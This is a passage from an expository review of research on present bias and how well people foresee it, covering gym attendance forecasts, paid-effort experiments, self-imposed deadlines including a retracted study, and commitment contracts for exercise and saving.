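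The discount formula is this simple only when every level of effort is equally likely, but the most profitable price per visit is below cost in the general model too. Gyms would offer cheap entry to both sophisticates and naifs, so its popularity doesn't show which kind of customer they have. Automatic renewal is better evidence, because a small obstacle to cancelling is most profitable when customers wrongly expect to deal with it soon. In a survey of 97 clubs in the Boston area, DellaVigna and Malmendier found that 87 offered a monthly contract that renewed automatically. The monthly and annual contracts charged nothing per visit.

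### Asking members and checking the records

A person's choice of gym contract suggests how often she expected to go, but she may have chosen it for some other reason. To show that her forecast was wrong, a researcher has to ask her how often she expects to go and then count her visits.

Garon, Masse and Michaud (2015), in *Health club attendance, expectations and self-control*, compared expected and actual attendance at a health club in Montreal. About 57 percent of members paid more per visit than the price of a single visit. Garon and colleagues (2013) put that share at 41 percent in an earlier version of the paper. They also reported that almost all members had chosen the right contract for the number of visits they expected when they signed, so those who overpaid had mostly misjudged how often they would go.

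In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2015) recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not go to a gym regularly, and analyzed data from 111 of them. They offered about half of the participants $100 to go twice a week for a month. Before and after that month, they asked everyone to predict their attendance in five later weeks, then used card swipes to count their visits.

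When asked before the month, participants predicted 2.5 to 5.5 times as many gym visits as they made, and when asked after it, they predicted 2 to 4 times as many. The ratios are so large partly because participants rarely went. Nearly half had not visited the campus gym at all in the 37 weeks before the study. In absolute terms, they overestimated by roughly one or two visits a week.

Acland and Levy checked the predictions with a second measure. They showed participants coupons that would pay between $1 and $7 for each day they went to the gym in a particular week, and asked them to choose between each coupon and various fixed sums. Someone who thinks a $3 coupon is as good as $9 presumably expects to go about three times. The valuations implied nearly as many visits as the direct predictions, so the optimism was not just due to careless answers. But they implied slightly fewer visits,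 which means that participants put no extra value on being paid to go. People who foresaw a self-control problem might have valued a coupon at more than they expected to earn from it, because it would encourage them to go.

In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers fitted a model to these results and estimated that participants failed to foresee 67 percent of their present bias, an awareness share of about a third. A person with β = 0.7, for example, would have a β̂ of 0.9. The estimate depends on strong assumptions, and some of the optimism had another source. Predictions fell by about three quarters of a visit per week between the two meetings, even when the researchers compared predictions made equally far ahead. Students may have overestimated their free time at the start of the semester. Participants who had been paid to go also made about 0.19 more visits a week afterwards,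 an increase they apparently didn't foresee. Naivete about present bias can't explain why these forecasts were too low. Acland and Levy suggest the cause is projection bias, in which people who have not yet formed a habit don't imagine how it will change what they want.

### Forecasts from regular members

Carrera and colleagues studied 1,248 people who already used their gym. They had gone 6.9 times on average in the previous four weeks. Their best guess was that they would go 11.5 times in the next four weeks if they got no reward. Those randomly assigned no reward went 7.2 times.

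With a reward of $7 per visit, participants predicted 17.7 visits and made 13.3. They expected the reward to add 6.2 visits and it added 6.1, so they predicted its effect almost exactly, but they overestimated how often they would go without it.

Participants also valued the smallest rewards at more than the money they expected to earn from them. With a reward of $1 per visit, they expected to go 12.92 times on average, but considered the offer as good as $18.30 for certain. Leaving out this first dollar, the researchers' preferred estimate of the behavior change premium is $1.20 for each dollar added to the reward. Participants expected each added dollar to bring 0.67 more visits, so they were willing to pay $1.78 for each extra visit. The measure is very noisy for individuals, and negative in a third of cases.

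To estimate β and β̂ from these numbers, Carrera and colleagues used the fact that present bias shrinks only the later benefit of a visit. If a later charge cancelled that benefit, present bias would have nothing to shrink, and forecasts and behavior should agree. They plotted predicted and actual visits against the reward and extended the two lines to the point where they meet. The charge at that point equals the benefit, which they estimated at $9.66 per visit. Given that benefit, they could infer how much present bias people expect from the premium, and how much more they have from the gap between predicted and actual visits.

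The estimates are 0.55 for β and 0.84 for β̂, so the awareness share is 0.16/0.45, or 36 percent. By the long-run criterion, one more visit would be worth about $4.39 to a member who is indifferent between going and not going that evening. The estimates change little under a different assumption about how effort varies (0.51 and 0.82). The awareness share was about the same for people who had recently gone often and people who had gone rarely.

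An unusually busy month probably doesn't explain the gap between forecasts and attendance. The study ran in three waves between October 2015 and spring 2016, and participants in the earlier waves also overestimated their attendance by about four visits.

### Showing members their own record

Before asking for forecasts, Carrera and colleagues gave a random half of the participants information about their attendance. In the first wave, these participants saw a graph of their visits in each of the past 20 weeks. The graph had no effect on their forecasts or on the premium.

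In the later waves, the researchers also asked participants to work out their average weekly visits from the graph, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by one visit a week. This time forecasts fell but stayed above actual attendance. The estimated β̂ fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and the awareness share rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The premium rose from $0.66 to about $2.02 for each dollar added to the reward.

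The rise in the premium is the study's best evidence that members had misjudged their present bias and not just their schedules. Someone who learns that she will give in to temptation more often than she thought has a new reason to pay for encouragement, whereas someone who learns only that she will be busier should just lower her forecast. The estimates of β and of the benefit of a visit were also nearly identical with and without the information, as they should be if the information changed only what people believed about themselves.

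The experiment can't show whether the warning or the exercise with the graph caused the effect, because the researchers introduced them together. Members who read the warning that people go less often than they predict may also have concluded that the researchers wanted them to go more, and valued the rewards more highly partly for that reason. But the same information made members less willing to sign commitment contracts to go more often, which one wouldn't expect if they were trying to please the researchers.

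## How much of their own bias do people foresee in controlled work experiments?

Gym records show attendance, but not how tired or busy members were when they stayed home. Experiments with paid work remove much of that uncertainty because researchers choose a dull task, such as typing out strings of characters, and set the wage and the dates. Participants choose in advance how much work to do at each of several wages, and predict what they will choose on the day. When the day comes, they choose again. They know that a random draw will decide which choice counts.

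Because participants are offered different wages, researchers can estimate β from the number of tasks they choose. Suppose participants are paid after all the work is done. When a participant chooses for a later day, the effort and the pay are both in the future, so present bias shrinks them equally and doesn't affect her choice. When she chooses for today, the effort counts in full but the pay counts for only β times its value. She should therefore choose as many tasks today as she would have chosen in advance for a wage β times as high.

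Suppose a participant decides in advance that she would do 40 tasks at 20 cents each, 38 at 18 cents, and 35 at 16 cents. She predicts that on the day she will do 38 tasks at 20 cents, but she does only 35. She predicted as if the wage were 18 cents and worked as if it were 16 cents, so her β̂ is 18/20, or 0.9, and her β is 16/20, or 0.8. Her awareness share is therefore 50 percent, although she foresaw only 2 of the 5 tasks she would drop, or 40 percent.

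### From money to effort

Older experiments mostly asked people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. But people don't have to spend money when they receive it. Someone who takes $20 today may save it, and someone who waits for $25 may spend savings in the meantime, so the choice may reveal little about when people want to enjoy what the money buys. Unlike money, effort can't be saved or borrowed, and people feel it when they exert it.

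In *Working Over Time* (2013), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger compared present bias for money and effort by having the same participants divide both sums of money and amounts of tedious work between two dates. Cerrone and colleagues give the estimates from the version published in 2015. For effort, β was 0.89, clearly below 1. For money, it was 0.99, which was not statistically significantly different from 1. The experiment did not measure β̂.

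### Predictions of one's own work

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin also asked participants to predict their own future choices. Over seven weeks, 100 participants transcribed characters for various wages. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which is the pattern described by β, the present-bias parameter.

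The estimate of β was about 0.83. The estimate of β̂ was 1.00 to 1.01, so participants as a group predicted that they would choose to do about as much work on the day as they chose in advance. Person-by-person estimates showed slightly more awareness. Participants foresaw 9 to 18 percent of their bias according to the abstract on Rabin's website, and no more than 24 percent according to the published abstract.

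Augenblick and Rabin also found projection bias. Participants wanted 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks when asked right after working than when asked before. This effect is about as large as that of present bias, so plans and forecasts can depend heavily on when a researcher asks for them. People make the same mistake about others. In *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias*, rested people overestimated tired workers' willingness to work by about 50 percent, and tired people underestimated rested workers' willingness by about 21 percent.

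Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, asked whether people overlook present bias in others as much as in themselves. Her participants worked in one-minute rounds, watching a stream of characters and pressing a key whenever an asterisk appeared. In each of four weekly sessions, they chose how many extra rounds to do, from 0 to 70, at wages between 10 and 30 cents a round. The 198 people who finished the experiment chose an average of 30.0 rounds when deciding in advance and 26.5 when they had to start immediately.

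Some participants predicted their own later choices, some predicted the average choices of the others, and some did both. Participants chose about 3.3 fewer rounds of work on the day than in advance, after adjusting for wages. They foresaw virtually none of this drop in their own choices but expected a drop of about 1.4 rounds in other participants' choices.

Fedyk estimated β at 0.82 in the published version of *Asymmetric Naïveté* (2024). Participants thought that other people's β was 0.87 and that their own was 1.03. They therefore foresaw none of their own present bias but 0.13/0.18, or 72 percent, of other people's, although the raw numbers of rounds in the earlier version put the share for other people at 1.4/3.3, or 42 percent. Participants evidently knew that people put off unpleasant work but didn't expect to do so themselves.

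A small classroom survey gave a similar result. Fedyk asked 57 accounting students in San Francisco to predict when they would email their instructor the name of a company they wanted to analyze. Emailing early was an advantage because no two students could have the same company. On average, the students predicted that they would email 22 days before the deadline and their classmates 9 days before it. The class actually emailed an average of 7 days before the deadline.

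Overconfidence about self-control may not be the only reason people expect less bias in themselves than in others. Laboratory participants who saw the largest difference between themselves and others also tended to be more optimistic about how much they would enjoy the task and how much time they would have. Someone who expects a free afternoon next Tuesday will predict that she will do a lot of work, and her estimated β̂ will be high even if she knows perfectly well how she reacts to unpleasant work. The gym studies had the same problem.

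### Separating effort from money

The calculation with the 40 tasks assumed that present bias makes people discount later pay as much as later effort. Augenblick and Rabin made the same assumption, as did Fedyk, despite the evidence that people show little present bias for money.

The assumption matters most for the predictions. Suppose a participant has no present bias about money, so that later pay counts in full. In advance, she takes on a lot of work because the effort seems smaller from a distance. On the day, she weighs the full effort against the full pay and chooses less work. But she could predict that choice correctly without knowing about her bias, by asking how much work the pay is worth. If she were naive, she would instead mispredict how much *more* work she will be willing to take on tomorrow for the day after.

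On the first day of a three-day experiment, Cerrone and colleagues therefore asked participants to predict two choices they would make on Day 2: how much work to do that day and how much to do on Day 3. A naif expects the two amounts to differ only by ordinary discounting, while someone who foresees her bias expects to choose less work for Day 2 because of it. The size of the difference is used to estimate β̂ for effort.

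To measure present bias for money, the researchers paid everyone on the evening of Day 3. On that day both the work and the pay were immediate, while on Day 2 the pay was a day away. People who were present-biased about money would have worked more on Day 3 than on Day 2 for the same wage. The researchers found no clear sign of this.

| Study | What it measured | β | β̂ | Awareness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
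| Augenblick and colleagues | Effort | 0.89 | not measured | – |
| | Money | 0.99 | not measured | – |
| Augenblick and Rabin | Effort and money together | 0.81–0.84 | 1.00–1.01 | about 0 (pooled), 9–18% (individual) |
| Fedyk | The same, beliefs about oneself | 0.82 | 1.03 | 0 |
| | The same, beliefs about others | 0.82 | 0.87 | 72% |
| Cerrone and colleagues | Effort | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 | 57–67% |
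| | Money | 0.93–1.09 | 0.95–1.04 | – |

The table leaves out the awareness shares for money because a person with no bias has nothing to foresee.

### Seven answers from one dataset

Different calculations give very different figures for the same 80 participants, so the 57 to 67 percent for effort may disagree less clearly with the two earlier studies than it seems to.

Participants chose how many "jobs" to do and predicted how many they would choose. Each job required one more transcription task than the last, so three jobs meant 6 tasks in total and thirteen meant 91. After adjustment for the dates of work and pay, participants chose 4.17 more tasks for a later day than for the same day, and predicted a difference of 3.09. Measured in jobs, the actual difference was 0.52 and the predicted difference was 0.33.

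| Calculation | Foreseen / actual | Awareness share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 3.09 / 4.17 | 74% |
| Number of jobs | 0.33 / 0.52 | 63% |
| Number of jobs, without one participant | 0.17 / 0.53 | 32% |
| Pooled model, with δ estimated | 0.20 / 0.30 | 67% |
| Pooled model, with δ fixed at 1 | 0.12 / 0.21 | 57% |
| Pooled model, same β for effort and money | 0.26 / 0.29 | 90% |
| Augenblick and Rabin's individual method | – | 26% |

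In the third row, one person accounts for about half of the foresight in the job counts. Cerrone and colleagues left this participant out of their graphs of individual results because the person's predicted difference was 12.6 jobs. (People could choose only between 3 and 13 jobs, so part of that figure comes from the adjustment for dates.) The other 79 participants predicted an average difference of 0.17 jobs, and including this person raises the average to 0.33.

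The pooled estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for β̂ runs from 0.53 to 1.07 in one version of the model and from 0.63 to 1.13 in the other. Both intervals include 1, which would mean participants were completely naive, and the estimate of β, which would mean they were fully sophisticated.

Only the version with the same β for effort and money rules out complete naivete, but it fits the data significantly worse. It also estimates δ at 1.19 per day, which would mean that people care 19 percent more about each day than about the day before.

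The last row may be the most useful for comparing studies because it uses one method on two datasets. The estimate is 26 percent, compared with 9 to 18 percent, or at most 24, in the experiment the method came from. These figures are much closer to each other than the pooled estimates are, and not far below the 36 percent that Carrera and colleagues estimated for gym members.

Cerrone and colleagues put more weight on their parameter estimates for individual participants. After they excluded three people with extreme values, 59 of the remaining 77 had correctly predicted the direction of their bias. These 59 included 20 who chose more work for the same day than for later, and had expected to. Across individuals, the correlation between β and β̂ for effort was 0.77, compared with 0.24 to 0.28 in Augenblick and Rabin's study.

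This is good evidence that people know something about how they differ from each other, but it is weaker than it looks. Both estimates for each participant rely on the same estimate of her day-to-day discounting, so an error in it pushes both in the same direction and makes them look more closely related than they are. Someone can also know that she is worse than most people at starting unpleasant work and still underestimate how bad she is.

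### Why the studies differ

Cerrone and colleagues suggest that their participants looked more aware partly because the sessions were one day apart rather than one week. People usually know how busy they will be tomorrow. If they are right, much of what a weekly experiment measures as naivete may be ignorance of how busy next week will be, and the one-day figure may overstate how well people foresee their behavior over months.

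Fedyk's participants predicted their future choice on the same screen where they made their choice in advance. Some may have typed the same number twice, which would make them look naive. But the participants who predicted other people's choices also answered two questions side by side, about what others would choose in advance and on the day, and gave different numbers. The layout alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between beliefs about oneself and beliefs about others.

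Cerrone and colleagues say that participants did the day's work between choosing and predicting, but their timeline of the sessions shows the predictions before the work. If the work did come first, participants made their predictions while tired, and projection bias would have led them to predict less work than they would have when rested. This should have little effect on the estimates of 0.80 to 0.88, which depend mainly on the difference between two predictions made at the same sitting. It would matter in the version with the same β for effort and money, which compares these predictions with choices made before the work. Lower predictions caused by tiredness could then be mistaken for awareness of present bias, which may be one reason why that version produces an awareness share of 90 percent.

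Two other differences between the studies probably don't explain why Augenblick and Rabin's participants looked almost completely naive. The reminders they received before the final choice should have made them look more aware. Treating effort and money alike raised the awareness share in the newer data, so if it had the same effect in Augenblick and Rabin's data, it doesn't explain the naivete either.

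The remaining explanation is chance, which could account for a lot because the samples were small. Cerrone and colleagues began with 138 people and analyzed 80, after some dropped out and the researchers excluded those who never varied their answers or whose choices were the least consistent. Fedyk began with 364 people, but only 198 finished, and 138 of those predicted their own choices. The stakes were also low. Participants in the three-day experiment earned about 35 pence a day for their transcription, on top of £9 for taking part.

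All these experiments may also understate present bias itself, because a random draw decides which choice counts. On the last day of the three-day experiment, for example, each choice had only a 1 in 15 chance of counting, so a participant who said she would do 50 tasks "now" knew that she probably wouldn't have to. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found much more present bias when they knew they would have to do the work they chose, as is usually the case with real chores.

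### People who would rather get it over with

Under the model, a present-biased person will put off an unpleasant task unless waiting makes it much worse. Recent studies, including an experiment designed to measure naivete, have found many people who do the opposite.

Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada gave participants one batch of transcription chores to complete on a day of their choice. The number of chores depended on the day, for example 16 on Monday, 20 on Tuesday or 25 on Wednesday. Each day participants chose between "today" and "not today", and they could not commit to a later date. They made these choices for the three-day schedule and for each pair of days within it.

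The comparison can reveal naivete without anyone having to make a forecast. Suppose that on Monday, someone would rather do 20 chores on Tuesday than 16 that day, but would rather do the 16 than 25 on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, she would rather leave the work until Wednesday. If she is naive and can choose any of the three days, she will wait on Monday, expecting to do 20 chores on Tuesday, and end up doing 25 on Wednesday. If she is sophisticated, she will foresee this and do the 16 on Monday.

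Hardly anyone behaved like either the naive or the sophisticated type. Participants chose to work today 78 percent of the time, and 52 percent of the time even when waiting would have reduced the number of chores. Some did 25 chores when they could have done 20 the next day, which took them about six extra minutes. Of the 82 people who finished the experiment, 50 never contradicted themselves, so the researchers could say little about how well people foresee their inconsistencies. When they fitted the usual model, β was 1.54, as if work tomorrow were about one and a half times as bad as work today.

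Sophistication can't explain why participants worked early. A sophisticate does a task early because she expects to put it off again, but with only two days available, anyone who waited on the first had to do the work on the second and couldn't delay again. Working early didn't save participants from logging in either, because everyone had to log in and do one chore on all four days, and the researchers sent daily reminders. Some may have worked early in case they had a bad day later, since anyone who failed to finish lost the whole $25 payment.

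Psychologists use the term "pre-crastination" for hurrying to start a task at the cost of extra effort. The Association for Psychological Science's *Get It Over With* reported research in which people took on more physical effort to be done with a task sooner. According to the abstract of *Precrastination scales with task difficulty in a random dot motion task*, other researchers have since found the same when people reach for objects and judge numbers. One explanation is that people want to clear the task from memory. These tasks take seconds, though, so they are only a loose guide to an evening's work.

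The form of the choice may reconcile these findings with the experiments that find present bias. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had participants divide work between two dates, so doing a little more on the first date still left some for the second. In the Canadian experiment, participants who worked today finished the whole batch. People may dislike immediate effort but also like being finished, and only the Canadian experiment let them finish on the first date. Not everyone prefers to finish early, even in longer jobs. Akin and Yavas (2023) gave people a project that lasted several periods and found that some worked later than they had planned, while a smaller group worked earlier.

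Even a mild liking for being finished could lead someone to work early. With a β of 0.89, 20 chores tomorrow weigh as much as 17.8 today, so present bias gives a person a reason to wait worth 2.2 chores. If being finished is worth 3 chores to her, she will do the work today. An observer might mistake her for a sophisticate guarding against her own procrastination, even though she had made no forecast about herself.

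## Do self-imposed deadlines show that people know they will procrastinate?

A researcher can offer people a binding deadline instead of asking them for forecasts. Suppose the person who has to write a report on one of four Saturdays gets such an offer a week before the first. The deadline would be that first Saturday, when she would miss only the mediocre film. A sophisticate should accept, because she expects that she would otherwise put the report off until the second Saturday and miss a better film. Someone with no present bias doesn't need the deadline, because she would write the report on the first Saturday anyway. A naif sees no need for it either, because she wrongly believes that she would do the same.

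Outside such a simple example, a deadline also has a drawback, since it stops people from waiting for a day when the work is easier. Someone who expects no trouble with self-control should therefore turn it down. For this reason, many economists have treated demand for early deadlines, and for commitment contracts in general, as proof that people foresee their own present bias. A commitment contract removes or penalizes a person's own later options, with no financial gain.

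### A famous experiment and its retraction

For two decades the best-known evidence came from Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*. In their first main study, 99 professionals in two sections of an executive course at MIT had to write three short papers. One section had evenly spaced deadlines, and students in the other set their own. In both sections, students lost 1 percent of the grade for each day a paper was late. Students who set their own deadlines could have made all three papers due on the last day, but 73 percent chose at least one earlier date. The section with evenly spaced deadlines averaged a higher final grade, 88.76 compared with 85.76.

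In the second study, 60 students had three weeks to proofread three documents, each with 100 errors. Students with weekly deadlines corrected an average of 136.1 errors, compared with 71.1 for those with a single deadline at the end. Students who set their own deadlines fell in between. Many readers concluded that people know they procrastinate and try to prevent it, but set their deadlines badly.

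*Psychological Science* retracted the paper in 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*). Before the retraction, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) had analyzed spreadsheets that the economist Kyle Hyndman received by email in 2006, and they could reproduce the published averages from them (*Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*). In the group with a single deadline, 18 of the 20 proofreaders matched another proofreader's number of corrections exactly on all three documents. People who did well on one document did hardly any better than others on the next.

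In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, the same three researchers recalculated the course grades. For 13 of the 49 students who set their own deadlines, the final grade in the spreadsheet differed from the recalculated one by a whole number of points. Twelve of the 13 differences supported a claim in the paper that students who spread out their deadlines did better than those who didn't. The recalculated grades did not support the claim.

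Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that someone had tampered with the data of both studies. Ariely had told Hyndman that the files might not be the actual data. Ariely (2026) then wrote in *An Update* that he could not answer the questions about the experiments from his records or memory. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, asked the journal to retract the paper.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the proofreading study and found that deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. Responding to the analysis, Wertenbroch accepts that the retracted paper's key findings are invalid, but points out that participants in the replication still chose costly deadlines. The evidence that people are willing to bind themselves therefore doesn't depend on the retracted paper.

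### Setting deadlines and missing them

The same two economists had already run a larger experiment at New York University, described in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019). They paid 278 students to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words on a website. Most students needed less than an hour per list. Some had a week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each. A student who missed a deadline, even a self-imposed one, earned nothing for that list.

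Many students took the risk. With a single list, 31 percent of those who had the option set an early deadline. With three lists, between 33 and 62 percent set one for the first list, depending on the session. But the deadlines did not help them finish:

| Share of lists completed | Own deadlines | Evenly spaced deadlines | Final deadline only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 57% | – | 46% |
| Three lists | 37% | 41% | 47% |

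The difference for a single list is not statistically significant, but with three lists, students who could set their own deadlines did significantly worse than those who had only a final deadline. Students who gave each list a later deadline than the one before completed 25 percent of their lists, compared with 55 percent for those who gave two or more lists the same deadline, but the groups were small and this difference could be due to chance. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) also found no benefit from deadlines when they paid students to study for 75 hours over five weeks, as weekly minimums did not lead more of them to finish.

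Bisin and Hyndman trace the failures largely to mistakes in the lists. The website told students when a list contained an error but not where it was, and those who started late had little time to find it. Students who started a few hours before a deadline finished less than half the time, while those who started a week or more ahead finished at least 70 percent of the time. Of the students who gave up on the first list, 92 percent never submitted an attempt at the second. Students with three lists had overestimated their chances at the start, when they put the probability of finishing all three at 83 to 90 percent on average. No more than 38 percent of any group finished the third.

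A student may therefore set a deadline because she rightly expects to put the work off, then miss it because she misjudged how hard the work would be. Her choice might reveal something about her β̂, but it doesn't show that she can predict her own behavior.

Bisin and Hyndman also tried to work out which students were present-biased. Finishing times alone are weak evidence of present bias, so they used survey answers to predict who would set a deadline and labeled those students present-biased. With a single list, these students finished later than the others, as one would expect. With three lists, when they could not choose their own deadlines, they finished just as early as the others. Bisin and Hyndman infer that repeated tasks helped these students control themselves and that the students had not foreseen this. But their labeling relies on the assumption that setting a deadline is a sign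 of present bias, and the students may have set deadlines for some other reason.

People might also set deadlines to serve as reminders. In a later session, the researchers let some students sign up for daily reminder emails. Of the 39 students offered these emails, 31 set deadlines, compared with 6 of the 16 who weren't offered them. If deadlines were a substitute for reminders, a smaller share of the students offered emails should have set them.

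### Why a sophisticate may refuse

Uncertainty can make commitment unattractive even to someone who foresees her bias perfectly. For the gym member described earlier, each visit brings a later benefit worth $10 and takes effort worth anything from $0 to $20. She wants to go whenever the effort is below $10, but with a β̂ of 0.8 she expects to go only when it is below $8.

A penalty of $2.50 for each evening she stays at home, payable later, would correct this exactly, because 0.8 × ($10 + $2.50) = $10. But the extra visits would gain her only 10 cents per evening, averaged over all evenings, because they fall on evenings when the effort is nearly as great as the benefit. She would still rightly stay at home on the half of evenings when the effort is above $10, and the penalties would cost her $1.25 per evening on the same average. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem. If it were large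 enough to get her to the gym every evening, the average effort would equal the benefit and she would gain nothing from going, whereas she expects to gain $2.40 per evening without a contract.

A sophisticate with β̂ = 0.6 would gain more from better attendance, 40 cents per evening. But she would need a penalty of $6.67 to achieve it, which would cost her $3.33 per evening on average. She has more reason than the first member to refuse because she foresees more bias, so a refusal doesn't show that someone is naive.

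Carrera and colleagues proved that the problem arises in many settings where the effort often exceeds the benefit. In one of their examples, every level of effort is equally likely, as it is here. If the effort exceeds the benefit at least 20 percent of the time, nobody with a β̂ of 0.8 or more wants a commitment contract of any size. Contracts are more attractive for tasks whose burden is predictable. This may be why Bisin and Hyndman's students set the fewest and least strict deadlines in the end-of-semester session, when they had exams and final projects to fit in.

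### Why people accept commitments they have no use for

Surprisingly many people accept commitment, given how few should want it. Carrera and colleagues list 33 studies in which researchers offered people some form of commitment. When the contract carried a penalty, an average of 22 percent of people accepted if their own money was at stake and 47 percent if it was the researchers' money.

Some people may accept a commitment contract by mistake. Suppose that 5 percent of people want a contract, and that one person in ten picks the wrong option. Of every 1,000 people, 45 accept because they want the contract and 95 accept by mistake, so take-up is 14 percent. The errors don't cancel out because 950 people could accept by mistake, while only 50 could refuse by mistake. Others may accept because they like to say yes, feel pressure to do so, or assume that a contract offered to them must be useful.

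Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger offered participants a commitment in their experiment on dividing tedious work between two dates. When it was free, 59 percent took it, although only 33 percent had shown present bias in how they divided the work. Those who took it were more likely to have shown present bias than those who declined. Demand fell substantially once the commitment had even a small price, which suggests that many participants thought it was worth very little. Some may have accepted the free offer because they didn't care either way.

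The stakes in that experiment were also low, and some people will pay for a commitment when the problem is more serious. Frank Schilbach offered people in India payments that depended on passing an alcohol test. About half chose these over unconditional payments when the choice was free, and about a third still did when it cost them money.

To look for errors directly, Carrera and colleagues offered gym members some contracts that rewarded going more often and others that rewarded going less often. In one question, members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. In another, the condition was going 11 times or fewer. The researchers asked similar questions about 8 and 16 visits.

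| Threshold | Took the contract to go at least this often | Took the contract to go less often | Share of those who took "more" who also took "less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

A member who fears exercising too little might want a contract to exercise more, and one with the opposite fear might want a contract to exercise less, but nobody needs both at the same threshold. Yet people who took one contract were more likely than others to take its opposite, as we would expect if some people are especially prone to making mistakes or saying yes.

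Members don't seem to have misread the questions. Those who expected to make many visits thought they were likely to meet the terms of the contract to go more and unlikely to meet those of the contract to go less. This was true even of members who took both. Members who expected to exceed the limit by two or four visits were almost as likely to take a contract to go less as those who expected to stay under it, so expecting to stay under the limit anyway wasn't the main reason for signing.

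Attendance information made members more aware of their present bias and reduced take-up of the contracts to attend more often from 52 to 44 percent. If people signed because they foresaw their bias, take-up should have risen. It should fall if the contracts are like the penalties in the gym example, which look worse the more bias a person foresees. Members who overestimated their attendance the most were also slightly more likely to sign.

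About half the members who took a contract to go more refused the contract to go less. These members were no more willing than others to pay extra for a change in their behavior, as measured by the behavior change premium, which suggests that they were no more aware of needing help. The premium is so noisy for individuals that the researchers could have missed a modest connection, though it did rise with other signs of awareness, such as the gap between how often members wanted to go and how often they expected to.

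The contracts changed behavior. Carrera and colleagues assigned the 12-visit contract to some members at random, and it added 3.5 visits over four weeks for those who had wanted it and 4.0 for those who hadn't. But 35 percent of members who took up the contract missed the target and got nothing. The researchers estimate that the contract left those who chose it $18.69 worse off on average by the long-run criterion.

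### Commitments too weak to work

A contract chosen for good reasons can harm people who foresee only part of their present bias. Suppose a deposit into a savings account means giving up 100 pesos of spending today for a later benefit worth 120. A saver's true bias is β = 0.6, but she believes it is β̂ = 0.75. She expects to value the benefit at only 90 pesos when the deposit is due, so she knows that she won't save without help. She thinks an immediate penalty of 10 pesos for missing the deposit would be just enough to make her save. She doesn't want a larger penalty because an emergency might force her to pay it.

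When the deposit is due, she weighs the benefit at 72. A penalty of 28 pesos would have made her save, but a penalty of 10 doesn't, so she misses the deposit and pays the 10 pesos. A sophisticate would have set the penalty at 28, or refused the contract if she thought an emergency was too likely. A complete naif would have seen no need for a contract, because she would have expected to weigh the benefit at the full 120.

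John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested this idea with a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank offered people an account that committed them to regular deposits towards a goal such as school fees or house repairs. They chose their own penalty, which went to charity if they fell three deposits behind. Of the 423 people in the group offered the account, 114 (27 percent) took it. Eighty percent of those who took it chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed, 150 or 250 pesos depending on the goal.

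Fifty-five percent defaulted and lost roughly a day's wage. Of the 63 defaulters, 35 never made another deposit after the opening one. Bad luck doesn't explain this timing. In a later survey, people reported emergencies at a rate of about 2.8 percent per week, which would have spread the defaults over the months of the plan.

Still, the other 45 percent completed their plans, and two thirds of them later signed up for a second round, although signing up did not bind them financially. People offered the account, including those who turned it down, saved 429 pesos more on average than the control group. Average savings can therefore rise even when most of the people who accept a commitment pay for it and get little in return.

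John also tried to measure how much of their bias people foresaw. She asked them to choose between sums of money at different dates, and to imagine that they had won ten free restaurant evenings to use over two years. People said how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. Among people whose money choices showed present bias, those who reported more temptation were less likely to take the account, but tended to set higher penalties if they did. Both results fit the example of the saver, in which someone who foresees more of her bias either wants a stronger penalty or declines the account.

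However, the measure is rough, since people who reported more temptation were no more likely to show present bias in their money choices. The results on penalties also come from only 109 savers. Some people may have defaulted because they had overestimated their income, or because a salesperson had talked them into the account.

Liang Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they offered people in India with high blood pressure the chance to prepay for doctor's visits. According to John's review, about 14 percent accepted, and only 34 percent of those went to any of the visits they had paid for. Carrera and colleagues report the study's estimates as 0.37 for β and 0.8 for β̂, which gives an awareness share of 0.20/0.63, or 32 percent. Bai and colleagues concluded that the contracts probably did more harm than good. But the estimates are based on which contracts patients chose, so patients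 who accepted by mistake or out of politeness could distort them.

### Workers who chose more than once

The best evidence for taking demand for commitment seriously comes from a study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015). The workers could choose a daily target, and if they missed it they earned only half as much for the day's work. Meeting the target earned them nothing extra, so the contract had no financial advantage. They took it 36 percent of the time, and John reports that they met 97.4 percent of their targets. She attributes this high rate to the cautious targets that workers chose and to the large penalty, which the researchers had fixed. The savers in her own study could choose a penalty too small to make them follow through.

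Workers who showed more signs of present bias were also more likely to choose a target, but only after they had repeatedly had the chance to use one. Carrera and colleagues take the lack of this relationship in workers' first choices as a sign that errors affected those choices. They also note that if people can commit only to doing more, random errors inflate the share who appear to want commitment. The 36 percent may therefore be too high. But random errors would not make the more biased workers more likely to choose a target, so at least some of the experienced workers seem to have known that they needed one.

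It is less clear what they had learned. Some may have known from the start that they would slack off, and learned only that a target helped. Others may have seen from their own output that they worked less than they had planned. Only the second group would have changed their β̂, but researchers cannot tell the two groups apart by their choice of a target.

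## Do payday borrowers foresee that they will borrow again?

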